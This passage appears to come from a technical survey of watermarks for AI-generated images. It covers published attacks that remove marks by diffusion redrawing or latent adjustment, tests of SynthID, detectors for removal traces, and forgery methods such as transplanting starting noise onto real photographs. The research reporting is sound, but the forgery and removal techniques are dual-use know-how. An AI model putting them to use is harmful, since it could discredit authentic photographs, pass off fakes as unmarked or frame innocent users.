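The proof is hard to fault, so objections concern its assumptions. It counts a generated picture as good if it fits the prompt, so the walk may turn one dog on a bicycle into another. Someone spreading a fake of a particular senator in a particular hospital bed needs that picture or one very close to it. If the judge also rejects pictures that aren't close to the starting one, the walk can reach far fewer pictures, and the proof no longer guarantees that it will reach an unmarked one.

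The judge also has to be right many times in a row. Automatic measures of quality are unreliable, and small errors add up over a long walk. The attack can also take a lot of computing power, even if it provably finishes in a feasible number of steps. An attacker with the skill and computing power to run it could more easily use a generator that adds no mark. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) regard the impossibility proof, which Ateniese co-wrote, as mainly of theoretical importance. They note that a mark that strong attackers can defeat may still help to screen out weaker ones.

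Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, because a better model is both a better judge and better at filling in patches. That weakens the objections about judgment and cost, but not the one about closeness. Gowal and colleagues at Google seem to accept the general point. They write that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

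### Marks trained to survive AI editing

Some designers train their marks to withstand generative editing. VINE, published in 2025, is trained on blurred images because AI edits tend to blur a hidden signal, and it uses a diffusion model to help embed the mark. TrustMark, another learned post-hoc watermark, is designed to survive a wide range of edits, and anyone can read its message.

Ni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing*, used Stable Diffusion to redraw images marked with TrustMark, VINE or StegaStamp. They could read every message in full before the attack, but afterwards they recovered the full message from 8% of the StegaStamp images, 12% of the TrustMark images and 20% of the VINE images. When they also used each mark's decoder to guide the redrawing towards an unreadable message, they recovered no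 messages at all. This stronger attack is realistic against TrustMark, whose decoder is public, but not against a mark whose provider keeps the decoder private.

The paper is less convincing about image quality. It reports that viewers could hardly tell the results from the originals, but it describes a redraw so complete that the original served only as a source of noise, which should produce a visibly different picture. The paper's detection figures therefore need checking against tests that used lighter attacks.

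In *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, Evennou and Kijak (2026) watermarked 5,000 photographs, then lightly redrew them with a diffusion model. A detector set to one false alarm in a million then missed 98% of the TrustMark images. The redraw typically changed pixel values by about 8 levels out of 255, compared with about 2.5 for the watermark. It defeated VideoSeal, another learned watermark, in only 83% of images. But compressing and rebuilding the picture defeated VideoSeal every time and TrustMark in 79% of cases, so neither watermark is more robust against every attack.

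VINE did much better than Ni and colleagues' figures suggest. In Cao and colleagues' tests, a light redraw left 92% of its bits readable, and only heavier or more specialised attacks brought that below 70%. VINE's training seems to have made its watermark harder to remove, but not impossible.

### MarkNull

MarkNull, the attack that Cao and colleagues published in August 2026, combines redrawing with a calculated change. It converts the picture into a public model's latent, which alone removes much of a post-hoc mark. It then estimates the starting noise by inversion and adjusts the latent until it is no longer correlated with that noise, while keeping the picture close to the original. The attacker needs a public generator but no detector, key or knowledge of the scheme. The mathematical guarantee for marks in the starting noise assumes that the public model and the provider's model use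 the same kind of latent, which an attacker can't check for a closed system.

The table gives their results for 100 images per watermark. The second column is an average over eight marks that carry messages, and guessing would give 50%. The third shows how often the detector still found Tree-Ring at a false positive rate of 1%. The quality score combines several automatic measures, and higher is better.

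| Attack | Bits still read correctly | Tree-Ring marks found | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% | – |
| Compress and rebuild | 80.2% | 83% | 3.42 |
| Light diffusion redraw | 78.8% | 78% | 3.78 |
| CtrlRegen+ (heavier, guided redraw) | 65.1% | 31% | 3.33 |
| NFPA (redraws the image as the next frame of a video) | 57.5% | 0% | 1.58 |
| Imprint (adjusts the latent using a public generator) | 57.4% | 34% | 3.14 |
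| UnMarker | 91.8% | 46% | 3.02 |
| MarkNull | 53.1% | 43% | 3.93 |

Most of the older attacks reduce image quality when they remove a mark. NFPA erased Tree-Ring completely but damaged the pictures the most. MarkNull left the fewest readable bits on average and had the best quality score, although four of the other attacks beat or nearly matched it on Tree-Ring.

The average of 53.1% makes MarkNull look slightly more effective than it is, because it combines marks that stayed above 50%, such as VINE at 64.9%, with marks pushed below it, such as Gaussian Shading at 41.6%, and the two partly cancel. An attack that leaves far fewer than half the bits correct has flipped the message more than erased it, so the provider can recover some of it by flipping the bits back. Cao and colleagues make this point about rival attacks on video. MarkNull's results are on average 7.3 points above or below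 the 50% expected from pure guessing, compared with the 3.1-point gap given by the plain average. A 100-bit mark left at VINE's level would have about 65 matching bits, which is the looser threshold discussed earlier, so a detector using that threshold would still catch many of those images but raise more false alarms.

### How well SynthID holds up

Cao and colleagues also tried nine attacks on SynthID, using 20 pictures from Imagen 3, one of Google's generators. Eight of the attacks, including the light diffusion redraw and both versions of MarkNull, removed the mark from all 20. The ninth, compressing and rebuilding the picture, removed it from none.

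The attack succeeded on all 20 pictures tested. Although the sample is small, the attack very probably works at least 86% of the time on pictures of the same kind, and even that rate would be a serious failure for the watermark. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of pictures, because all 20 came from one generator and one collection of prompts.

The choice of detector is a bigger problem. Cao and colleagues had no access to Google's detection software, so they uploaded the pictures to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asked it. They list no result for unattacked pictures. The failed attack partly fills this gap, since Gemini still reported the mark in all 20 of those pictures and could evidently detect it. But Lead Stories' *google gemini synthid detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) found that Gemini tended to repeat its answer about the first file for every later file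 in the same chat, a fault that Google said in July it had fixed. If the team checked several pictures per chat before then, one answer could have determined the results for a whole set of 20. All nine success rates are either 0% or 100%. The fault would produce this pattern, but so would attacks that work on either every picture or none.

Anyone can now repeat the test with a better tool, Google's standalone detector, which has been open to the public since October. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports that the detector can also show which regions of a partly edited picture carry the mark.

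These results are consistent with Google's own. Gowal and colleagues found SynthID-O more robust than competing post-hoc marks, but they tested it against common edits, not removal attempts. Cropping, compression and filters damage a picture's fine detail but don't replace it with detail generated by a model, as redrawing does. The academic marks behaved similarly in Cao and colleagues' tests, where blur and JPEG compression left about 94% of their bits readable on average and the light redraw left 79%.

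Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (July 2026) judged SynthID more favourably than the MarkNull paper did a month later. A person with only a phone's editing tools will probably fail to remove the mark, but someone who can run a diffusion model will probably succeed, since even the light redraw worked on every picture Cao and colleagues tried, and similar redraws have defeated many other faint post-hoc marks. How often they succeed, and how much they damage the picture, will remain uncertain until somebody repeats the test on more images with the proper detector. Cao and colleagues report that a milder version of MarkNull, still strong enough to remove SynthID, changed pixel values by about 14 levels out of 255. They judged image quality by automatic measures.

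### The traces that removal leaves

A defender can also look for signs of the attack. A redrawn picture carries faint traces of the model that redrew it, and a calculated change leaves unusual fine noise. If a detector can recognise these signs, the attacker has replaced the mark with another detectable signal.

Goonatilake and Ateniese trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of six attacks from ordinary pictures, with one classifier for each attack. The attacks included UnMarker, CtrlRegen+ and the random walk from *Watermarks in the Sand*. With the false positive rate set at about 1%, every classifier caught at least 99% of the attacked images. They then took 750 outputs from five of the attacks and counted how many had lost the watermark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped the classifier. Only one output met all three conditions. Some of the others still carried the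 watermark or differed too much from the original, so the classifiers may not have caught all of them.

The results of Evennou and Kijak are weaker, partly because they trained a single classifier for four attacks and held it to a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, it detected about 80% of the images from the most conspicuous attack, WMForger, but only 25% of those from the light diffusion redraw. The attacks that damaged the image least were generally the hardest to detect. The classifier also did worse on attacks left out of its training data, and it detected just 13% of the light redraw's images when that attack was excluded.

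An attacker can also try to fool the new classifier. Goonatilake and Ateniese added calculated changes to CtrlRegen+ images and got 99.97% of them past the existing classifier, but a classifier newly trained on the altered images separated them perfectly. Whichever side adapts last therefore has the advantage. A platform that keeps its pictures can recheck them with a newer classifier after the attacker can no longer change them, though a fake may have done harm by then.

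Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that a watermark can, in principle, be removed without leaving traces. An ideal remover would keep the content and redraw everything else exactly as it varies in unmarked pictures. No current tool comes close, but image models are moving in that direction as they learn to match real pictures more exactly. Neither team tested MarkNull. The MarkNull paper describes a detector that caught over 90% of attacked images for one watermark but had trouble telling the output of MarkNull's faster version from untouched pictures.

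A trace shows that a picture has probably been through a certain kind of processing, but not that it ever carried a mark. A watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can efficiently tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. Goonatilake and Ateniese show that, for such a watermark, no efficient test of the image alone can determine whether the remover started from a marked picture or an ordinary one. If such a test existed, anyone could detect the watermark by running the remover on a picture and testing the result.

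Harmless editing might leave similar traces, because some tools for reducing noise or enlarging photos use the same kinds of model. Evennou and Kijak's classifier wrongly flagged only one of 1,000 freshly generated AI images, so it does more than recognise the work of a diffusion model. *RemTraceNet* (2026) describes another detector of this type, but its experiments did not test whether the detector can tell deliberate removal from every kind of harmless editing. The detector also can't recover the lost message or identify whose mark it was.

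When a platform checks every picture, false alarms can outnumber real detections. Suppose a million pictures are posted and 1,000 of them have been through a removal tool. A classifier that catches 99% of these, with a false positive rate of 1%, would flag 990 of them along with about 10,000 pictures that nobody had tampered with. Only about one flagged picture in eleven would be a real case. A flag would justify a closer look, but a photographer whose night shot was flagged after AI noise reduction might need the camera's original file to clear it.

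## How marks are forged onto authentic photographs

A remover doesn't need to know anything about the mark, because almost any thorough redraw lowers the detection score. Raising the score of an unmarked photograph is harder. In the 100-bit example, an ordinary photograph matches about 50 bits, and random changes leave the count near 50 because they spoil about as many matches as they create. A forger who knew nothing about the mark would need millions of attempts to reach 75 matches. Forgers therefore need information about the mark, either from an image that carries it or from the provider's embedder.

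A forger has to put the watermark on a particular picture. Someone who wants to discredit a news photograph can't switch to one that is easier to attack, and has to keep the faces and text in the photograph intact because other people may have copies to compare it with. If the mark identifies a user or a model, the forged message must also be one the provider will recognise. Many published forgery results meet only some of these conditions, and some of the highest success rates are for newly generated images, not photographs.

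### Blending in a marked image

Saberi and colleagues tested a simple forgery alongside their removal attacks, in which the forger gets the provider's system to mark a picture of random noise, then blends that picture into a clean photograph. The photograph then carries the mark, and the noise looks like grain. They used photographs from ImageNet and tested both post-hoc marks and Tree-Ring. For every mark, the detector became worse at telling genuinely marked images from forgeries. RivaGAN, a learned post-hoc mark, resisted best, but some forgeries of it passed even at low false positive rates. The results are curves covering all thresholds, so they don't give a single success rate.

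The marked noise is hard to get. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) object that an image generator will rarely produce true noise on request and that a provider could easily refuse to. They add that if the mark identifies the user, the forged photograph will be traceable to the forger, who had to request the noise picture. A mark that only labels an image as AI-made would not identify the forger in this way.

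Noise also carries marks poorly. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, repeated the method on four post-hoc marks. Blending changed pixel values by about 21 levels out of 255, which is easy to see, yet on three of the four marks the decoder read only 52% to 61% of the message bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

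A flat grey picture worked much better. The forger knows exactly what it looked like before marking, so subtracting the original leaves only the mark. When added to a photograph, this difference changed pixel values by less than one level, and the decoder read between 80% and 100% of the bits for three of the marks. Souček and colleagues treat this only as a baseline, because it requires access to the embedder, which they consider impractical. But a commercial generator that marks whatever its users request or upload seems to give them that access. The provider could defend against this by leaving such flat images unmarked, an option that Gowal and colleagues allow for.

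### Learning the mark from one image

Souček and colleagues' own attack needs a single marked image and no access to the embedder or detector. It uses a preference model, a neural network that scores how clean an image looks. They trained it on pairs of an ordinary image and a copy with faint artificial waves, lines or noise added. If the ordinary image scores *a* and the copy scores *b*, the model's probability that the ordinary image is cleaner is *e*ᵃ/(*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ), and training pushes this probability towards 1.

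The forger alters the marked image in small steps that raise the score a trained network gives it. The difference between the marked image and the altered one is an estimate of the mark, which the forger adds to another photograph. The copy attack of 2000 worked the same way but used a denoising filter instead of a trained network.

The model never saw a real watermark in training. When the team trained a version on the four real marks, it did worse. For MBRS, one of the four, the share of correct bits fell from 83% to 67%. The team thinks the real marks were too much alike, so the model learned their patterns too narrowly.

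To test forgery, they marked 100 images from a large photograph collection, estimated the marks, and added them to 100 images from outside that set. The table gives the share of message bits that each mark's real decoder then read correctly. The last column converts the paper's quality measure into a typical change in pixel value, out of 255.

| Method | What the forger needs | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | VideoSeal | Typical change |
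|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise blending | Use of the embedder | 82% | 61% | 52% | 53% | 21 |
| Grey image | Use of the embedder | 100% | 80% | 54% | 83% | 0.6 |
| Averaging | 100 images with the same message | 100% | 91% | 61% | 59% | 12 |
| Warfare (a network trained to add the mark) | 1,000 images with the same message | 93% | 50% | 53% | 74% | 3 |
| Difference left by a diffusion redraw | One marked image | 100% | 83% | 59% | 75% | 12 |
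| Preference model | One marked image | 100% | 83% | 61% | 83% | 7 |

These figures give the share of bits that the forgery got right, and whether a detector accepts the forgery depends on its threshold. In the 100-bit example, a forgery with 83% of the bits right would pass both of the thresholds discussed earlier, while one with 61% would pass neither. Because the 83% is an average, the forgery may still have failed on some photographs.

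In the redraw row, the forger gets the estimate from a removal tool. On three of the marks, this estimate works about as well for forgery as the preference model's, but it damages the image more because it also contains the detail that the diffusion model replaced.

Averaging works well for forging CIN and MBRS marks because their patterns hardly vary from picture to picture. VideoSeal's pattern does vary, so it mostly averages out, but copying it from a single picture still works. According to Souček and colleagues, VideoSeal's embedder adapts the mark to the image, but its decoder detects the mark largely regardless of whether it fits the image. TrustMark was hard to forge by any method, possibly because its decoder does depend on the image. Souček and colleagues recommend training decoders to reject marks taken from other pictures.

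The same preference model can also remove marks. After removal, VideoSeal's bits could be read no better than by guessing, but 82% of CIN's bits were still readable, even though the model had forged CIN's marks perfectly. CIN's marks are unusually visible and carry only 32 bits, with a lot of repetition.

Souček and colleagues did not test SynthID, and they found that their method can blur fine natural texture, such as the surface of water. Other attacks in this family need far more material. In their survey, Cao and colleagues describe one such attack, DiffForge, which first trains a diffusion model on a collection of the provider's marked images.

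### Transplanting the starting noise

The preference model can't forge marks written into a generator's starting noise. Those marks affect which objects appear and where, so they leave no faint pattern to subtract. Müller and colleagues showed that a forger can copy the noise instead.

The forger takes one marked image, perhaps one that another user has posted, and inverts it with a public generator to estimate its initial latent. The estimate contains the mark along with the rest of the noise, and the forger doesn't need to separate the two. The forger can then use the estimate in two ways.

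In reprompting, the forger starts the public generator from the copied noise with a new prompt, producing a picture that need not resemble the first. When the provider inverts the new picture, it recovers roughly the same noise and finds its own mark. Cao and colleagues call this a replay of the signal, which is possible because the mark is tied to the noise, not to what the image shows.

In imprinting, the forger starts with an existing picture, which can be a real photograph. The forger converts it into a latent *z* and looks for a change *δ* that makes this quantity small:

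‖*I*(*z* + *δ*) − *n*‖

Here *I* is inversion and *n* is the noise copied from the marked image. The altered photograph still shows the same scene, but inverting it gives noise close to *n*. Müller and colleagues illustrate this by moving the mark from a generated picture of a diving cat onto a photograph of the moon landing. Their removal attack uses the same method but aims for −*n* instead of *n*.

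The tests covered Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. Gaussian Shading encrypts a message and, in its default version, uses it to set the sign of each number in the starting noise. The forger always worked with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The imprinting columns give results from the longest runs, on 100 real photographs per model, and the reprompting columns cover 1,000 new images per model.

| Provider's model | Gaussian Shading, new images | Gaussian Shading, real photographs | Tree-Ring, new images | Tree-Ring, real photographs |
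|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 98.3% | 100% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 99.5% | 100% | 96.8% | 99% |
| PixArt-Σ | 93.4% | 96% | 87.5% | 84% |
| FLUX.1 | 65.6% | 95% | 12.8% | 23% |

The detector's false positive rate was one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring, so the Gaussian Shading results are more impressive. Whenever the detector accepted a forged Gaussian Shading mark, it also identified which of 100,000 users the forger had copied the image from, and attributed the picture to that user. Someone who had only shared a harmless generated picture could therefore be blamed for a picture they didn't make.

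Reprompting succeeded more often when the forger made several attempts per marked image. With FLUX.1, the success rate rose from 65.6% to 88% for Gaussian Shading and from 12.8% to 35% for Tree-Ring. The higher rates count a success if any of the attempts passed, but a forger without access to the detector wouldn't know which attempt to use.

The columns for new images are also of little use for judging whether photographs can be discredited, because a reprompted picture really is AI-made. If the mark indicates only that AI made the image, the detector's answer is correct, and the forgery lies in which provider and user the mark identifies. This can damage a provider's reputation or incriminate a user, but only imprinting makes an authentic photograph look fake.

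Imprinting damages the photograph, changing pixel values by about 17 levels out of 255 in the shortest runs and about 25 in the longest. The shortest runs were enough to forge Gaussian Shading on 99% of photographs for Stable Diffusion XL but on only 26% for FLUX.1. Müller and colleagues attribute the large pixel differences partly to slight shifts in edges. They considered the damage acceptable in all but the longest runs, based on a measure designed to track human perception.

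Faces and small text are distorted most, because even converting a photograph into a latent and back alters them. The team therefore tried a version that pastes the original pixels back into chosen areas. A forger could then keep a politician's face exactly as the camera recorded it and put the mark in the rest of the picture.

*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the imprinting attack on 100 photographs with six kinds of mark and five models. In the longest runs, the forger succeeded 79% to 100% of the time against Gaussian Shading and TAG, a newer mark that also stores bits in the noise. Tree-Ring and three other marks that use the noise's frequencies were much harder to forge when the provider's model was unlike the forger's. When the provider used FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3, the forger succeeded on at most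 4% of photographs for the other three marks, but Tree-Ring was forged on 14% with FLUX.1 and 63% with Stable Diffusion 3.

Lee and colleagues needed 15 to 20 minutes on a professional graphics card to imprint one photograph, while a reprompting attack took 30 seconds to four minutes. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026), a reproduction of the Tree-Ring attack, puts the difference in cost at about a hundredfold.

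Faster methods for existing pictures have since appeared. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the slow search with a redraw that puts the copied mark into the chosen picture. According to *Forging Tree-Ring*, marks forged by this kind of attack have been detected at rates that reach 100% in the best case, across two dozen combinations of model, data and mark. The redraw can also strip a post-hoc mark that the picture already carried. A photograph with an invisible mark of authenticity might lose it and gain an "AI-made" mark in the same step.

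A stricter threshold does little to stop forgeries made with transplanted noise. Müller and colleagues found that the scores of their forgeries overlapped with those of genuine marked images that had undergone ordinary edits, and even with those of some unedited ones. Any threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject many real marks.

### Copying a mark that nobody can read

PRC, named after the pseudorandom error-correcting code it uses, is the best-known undetectable watermark for images. It makes the starting noise look like ordinary noise to anyone without the key. A forger can't read the mark or even confirm that it is there, but may still be able to copy it.

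A forger can copy a mark without being able to read it. Inversion requires a generator but no key, and the copied noise includes the mark whether or not anyone can recognise it. The forger only has to know that the image came from a provider that marks its output, and providers usually announce that they do.

In November, *Reject and Report* (2026) measured how often a PRC detector with no added defence accepted forged marks. When the forger used Stable Diffusion 2.1, the detector accepted 95.6% of reprompted images and 99% of imprinted ones. With the older version 1.5, it accepted 75.1% of reprompted images and again 99% of imprinted ones.

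Lee and colleagues' results look more favourable to PRC. When the forger and the provider both used Stable Diffusion 2.1, 97.4% of reprompted images passed, but when they used different models, the rate was usually below 3% and never above 12%. When both used Stable Diffusion 3, the rate is 95.2% in the paper's table but 52.7% in its text. Lee and colleagues did not test imprinting on PRC because they expected it to be less effective than reprompting, but *Reject and Report* found otherwise.

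The two sets of results are compatible if the success of a forgery depends on how closely the models are related. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 are closely related, and Müller and colleagues had already found that forgery works best when the two models convert images into latents in similar ways. Even models trained separately on different pictures could be similar enough if they shared a design.

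PRC probably resists forgery in the other cases because its detector tolerates fewer errors in the noise. When a forger with Stable Diffusion 3 attacked a provider using version 2.1, 99.1% of Gaussian Shading forgeries passed but only 11.7% of PRC forgeries did, even though the forger's estimate of the noise should have been about equally good for both. Lee and colleagues credit PRC's undetectability, which they say prevents the forger from estimating the noise accurately, but that explanation is doubtful because inversion makes no use of the mark.

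### The distortion left by a different model

Lee and colleagues' main result, presented in June 2026, concerns what happens when the forger's model differs from the provider's. They treat the forger's copy of the noise like a compressed file, which loses accuracy when it holds too little information. Their lower limit on the average squared error *D* in the copy is:

*D* ≥ *D*ᵢᵣᵣ + *σ*² · 2^(−2(*R* − *I*))

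*R* is the amount of information about the noise that the forger extracts from the marked image, and *σ*² is the noise's variance. *D*ᵢᵣᵣ measures the mismatch between the two models, and *I* is the information lost because of it. As *R* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but *D*ᵢᵣᵣ doesn't change. More computing power therefore can't bring the error below *D*ᵢᵣᵣ, though a model closer to the provider's can lower *D*ᵢᵣᵣ itself.

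The proof of the formula assumes, without deriving it, that *D*ᵢᵣᵣ, a difference between probability distributions, can be added to a squared error. The paper's measurements are better evidence. On a scale where two unrelated samples of noise would differ by about 2, the provider's own inversion of a Tree-Ring image from Stable Diffusion 3 had an error of 0.57, while a forger's inversion with version 2.1 had an error of 1.50. When both used version 2.1, the errors were 0.25 and 0.62 respectively.

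A forgery can succeed despite an error of 1.5. That error corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between the real noise and the copy, if both have the same variance, so each number keeps its sign about 58% of the time. Suppose a mark stores each message bit in the signs of 64 numbers so that the bit can survive editing. A majority vote among the 64 would recover the bit about 90% of the time. In the 100-bit example, the forgery would match about 90 bits and pass easily.

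The distortion may still reveal the forgery. A provider that knows the original noise can check whether the noise recovered from a suspect image differs too much from it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, such checks separated forgeries from genuine images almost perfectly for most pairs of different models. *Reject and Report* later tried the same two checks on PRC forgeries made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the detector still accepted 73% and 83% of the reprompted images and at least 97% of the imprinted ones. With version 1.5, the better check flagged 70.5% of the reprompted images and 63% of the imprinted ones. This fits the June finding that a poorer match leaves a clearer trace, and it means that a forger with a close match leaves little trace.

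Lee and colleagues consider a perfect match between the forger's model and the provider's unrepresentative of real threats. That is reasonable if the provider keeps its generator private, but not if it runs an openly published model that the forger can also download. A mismatch doesn't always protect the provider either. Using Stable Diffusion 3, which has a more detailed latent, the forger got a provider using version 2.1 to accept 97.2% of reprompted Tree-Ring images.

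### Marks in generators that work with tokens

Autoregressive image generators don't start from noise. They build an image from tokens, small visual units drawn from a fixed set, and predict each token from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts words. A provider can mark the image by using a key to make certain tokens slightly more likely. The detector converts an image back into tokens and checks whether the favored ones occur too often to be chance.

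*On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) reports that outsiders can transfer an autoregressive generator's watermark onto unrelated images, causing the detector to classify authentic pictures as AI-generated. The paper also reports that attackers can remove most of the recent watermarks of this type with limited loss of image quality, without access to the original generator or the watermark's secret settings.

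One of the marks it discusses, BitMark, is meant to help developers filter AI-made pictures out of the training data they collect from the internet, since training on too many of them can make a model worse. This gives honest people a reason to forge the mark. A photographer who doesn't want a picture used for training could add BitMark to it, and the filter would discard the picture as synthetic. The paper calls this "Watermark Mimicry". But anyone who later ran the BitMark detector on the picture would get false evidence that it was AI-made.

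### The disputed claim about SynthID

In April 2026, a software developer who goes by Aloshdenny claimed he had reverse-engineered SynthID and could strip its marks from generated images or insert them into other pictures. Weatherbed (2026) reported the claim in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* for the technology site The Verge. The developer said he needed only 200 images from Google's Gemini and some signal processing, with no neural networks or inside access. The images were plain black or white, and averaging them was supposed to reveal the watermark.

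Google rejected the claim. A spokesperson told The Verge, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." The Verge's report presents Google as disputing the whole claim, but it quotes no specific denial that the tool can insert a mark.

The developer's account of removal was also more modest than the headline claim. He said he couldn't delete the mark and had only disrupted the decoder enough that it failed, and he praised SynthID's engineering. Weatherbed had not tried the tool and said she couldn't vouch for it. In her view, SynthID did not appear to have been cracked to the point where an unskilled person could download a tool and remove or add marks.

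The principle behind the claim is sound. It combines averaging with the flat-image method, which let Souček and colleagues forge three of their four marks with almost no visible change. But the same method failed on TrustMark, and a pattern recovered from black images will work on a photograph only if SynthID's decoder detects it there. Finding a regular pattern in Gemini's output doesn't show that it will, and disrupting detection shows only that a mark can be damaged, not that it can be forged.

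A controlled test would insert the pattern into one copy of each of a set of photographs known to be unmarked, and make an equally strong but meaningless change to another copy. Google's detector would then have to find the mark only in the copies with the pattern, and the test would have to report the loss of image quality. The Verge's report describes no such test, so the claim that anyone can insert SynthID marks remains unproven. Anyone could now run one with Google's public detector.

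## Whether resisting removal makes forgery easier

Several papers on image watermarks state that a mark that resists removal must be easier to forge, but they mean different things by this. The claim can refer to where the provider sets the detection threshold, to a theorem about faint marks, or to the tolerance that lets a mark survive editing. Only the argument from tolerance has much to do with deliberate forgery, and the evidence for it is far stronger for some designs than for others.

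### Moving the threshold

As the 100-bit example showed, lowering the threshold catches more damaged marks and admits more false alarms. A longer mark makes a low threshold much cheaper. If the bits behave like independent fair coins, the chance that an unmarked image matches at least *k* of *n* bits is

*P* = [*C*(*n*, *k*) + *C*(*n*, *k* + 1) + … + *C*(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

where *C*(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of *n*. As *n* grows, the share of chance matches stays closer to one half, just as 400 coin tosses are far less likely than 100 to come up heads 65% of the time. The table requires 65% of the bits to match in each case. Its last two columns show how often a forger would pass after copying each bit correctly with the stated probability.

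| Bits in the mark | Matches required | False alarms per billion unmarked images | Forger with 61% of bits right | Forger with 83% of bits right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | about 1.8 million | 24% | almost always |
| 200 | 130 | about 13,000 | 14% | almost always |
| 400 | 260 | about 1 | 6% | almost always |

The 400-bit detector raises fewer false alarms than the 100-bit detector did at 75 matches, and it tolerates more damage. But the extra bits have to share the same picture and must be independent.

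The forgers in the table have the average scores that Souček and colleagues achieved from a single marked image, which were 61% on TrustMark and 83% on MBRS and VideoSeal. A longer mark stops the weaker forger, which can pass only by luck, but not the stronger one, which copies a larger share of the bits than the detector requires.

### A theorem about faint marks

Saberi and colleagues describe a "fundamental trade-off" between evasion errors and spoofing errors, and they prove it for marked images that someone has purified, meaning that a diffusion model has removed noise which the attacker added. The proof sets a lower limit on two error rates added together:

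missed marks + false alarms ≥ 1 − erf( √*ᾱ* · *W* / (2√(2(1 − *ᾱ*))) )

*W*, the distance between marked and unmarked images, is the smallest average change that would turn one collection into the other. *ᾱ* is the share of the picture's signal that remains after the attacker adds noise, so 1 means no noise and 0 means only noise. erf(*x*/√2) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lands within *x* standard deviations of its average.

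The simplest case is one unmarked picture and its marked version, a distance *W* apart. Adding noise shrinks that distance to √*ᾱ* · *W* and gives each picture a random error with a standard deviation of √(1 − *ᾱ*). The best detector sets its threshold halfway between the two, and it errs whenever the noise moves a picture past it. Removing the noise afterwards can't help the detector, because the diffusion model has only the noisy picture to work from and so can't add information about which of the two it came from.

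Suppose *ᾱ* is 0.5 and *W* is 2. The gap shrinks to 1.41 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the halfway line is one standard deviation from each picture. The detector misses at least 16% of marked images and wrongly flags 16% of unmarked ones, a total of 0.32. If *W* is 10, the line is five standard deviations from each picture, and the total can be as low as 6 in 10 million.

The total of 0.32 is the best case, and it includes a 16% false alarm rate that few providers could accept. In the same example, a detector limited to 0.1% false alarms would miss 86% of the marked images. Purification therefore makes the threshold trade-off much worse for faint marks.

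The guarantee is weak for the marks the team tested. The team used the average difference between marked and unmarked versions as an upper limit on *W*. This limit was about 4 to 7 for the faint marks, 17 for StegaStamp and 118 for Tree-Ring. With *ᾱ* at 0.5, a *W* of 4.2 guarantees a total error of at least 0.04. In the experiments, purification lowered the AUROC for several faint marks below 0.65, which means a total error of at least 0.7 for a detector with an ordinary error curve. The true *W* may be smaller than these averages, which would raise the guaranteed error, but the experiments are still better evidence that faint marks are easy to remove.

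The theorem has almost no bearing on forgery, even though it uses the term "spoofing error." Saberi and colleagues define this as the share of unmarked images that the detector reports as marked. In the theorem, those images have been through purification, but nobody has tried to put a mark on them. They note that purification can't add a particular mark to an image, because whoever runs it doesn't know the pattern. The theorem doesn't cover their actual forgery attack, a separate experiment that blends marked noise into a photograph.

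The theorem also does not show that stronger marks are easier to forge. A stronger mark has a larger *W*, which lowers the limit towards zero, so the theorem allows a detector that makes very few errors of either kind. Saberi and colleagues prove a second trade-off, between robustness and reliability, but it applies to classifiers that detect deepfakes without any watermark. Deepfakes look more and more like photographs, whereas a provider can choose how much its watermark changes an image.

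### Edits that change what the picture shows

A watermark's tolerance of edits can directly help a forger. A mark that survives cropping and compression will often also survive a change to one part of the picture, such as a person's face, so an attacker can alter a marked image and keep its original mark.

In *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on their own in-generation mark, PAI, and on EditGuard, a post-hoc mark designed to reveal tampering. The detector attributed 99% of the EditGuard images to their owner after edits in Photoshop and 99.15% after face swaps, but only 0.08% after a diffusion model redrew the whole picture. PAI's detector identified the right owner every time in all three tests.

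Whether a mark should survive an edit depends on what it means. If it means "AI made or edited this image," it is still true after a face swap on an AI-generated picture. A mark that identifies a user is more dangerous. If someone generates a harmless picture of a stranger and an attacker replaces the stranger's face with a senator's, the mark attributes the fake to the person who generated the original. A surviving mark of authenticity would be worse still, because it would certify a scene that never took place.

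Whether a watermark survives editing depends heavily on the kind of edit. Ni and colleagues destroyed StegaStamp, TrustMark and VINE marks with diffusion editing that redrew the images thoroughly. An attacker who wants to keep the mark can instead choose a tool that changes only the face.

PAI's detector is also meant to flag altered pictures. It flagged 80% of the Photoshop edits, 85% of the face swaps and 73% of the full redraws, so at least 15% of each kind passed as the owner's untouched work. EditGuard mapped the altered area more accurately than PAI after Photoshop edits, about as accurately after face swaps, and much less accurately after full redraws.

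Resistance to removal and resistance to forgery conflict here only for edits that change the image's meaning, because a forger can use any such edit that the mark survives. A mark can survive compression without surviving a face swap. The designer has to make the detector respond differently to the two, even though both may alter the pixels by similar amounts.

### Finding the mark through what it survives

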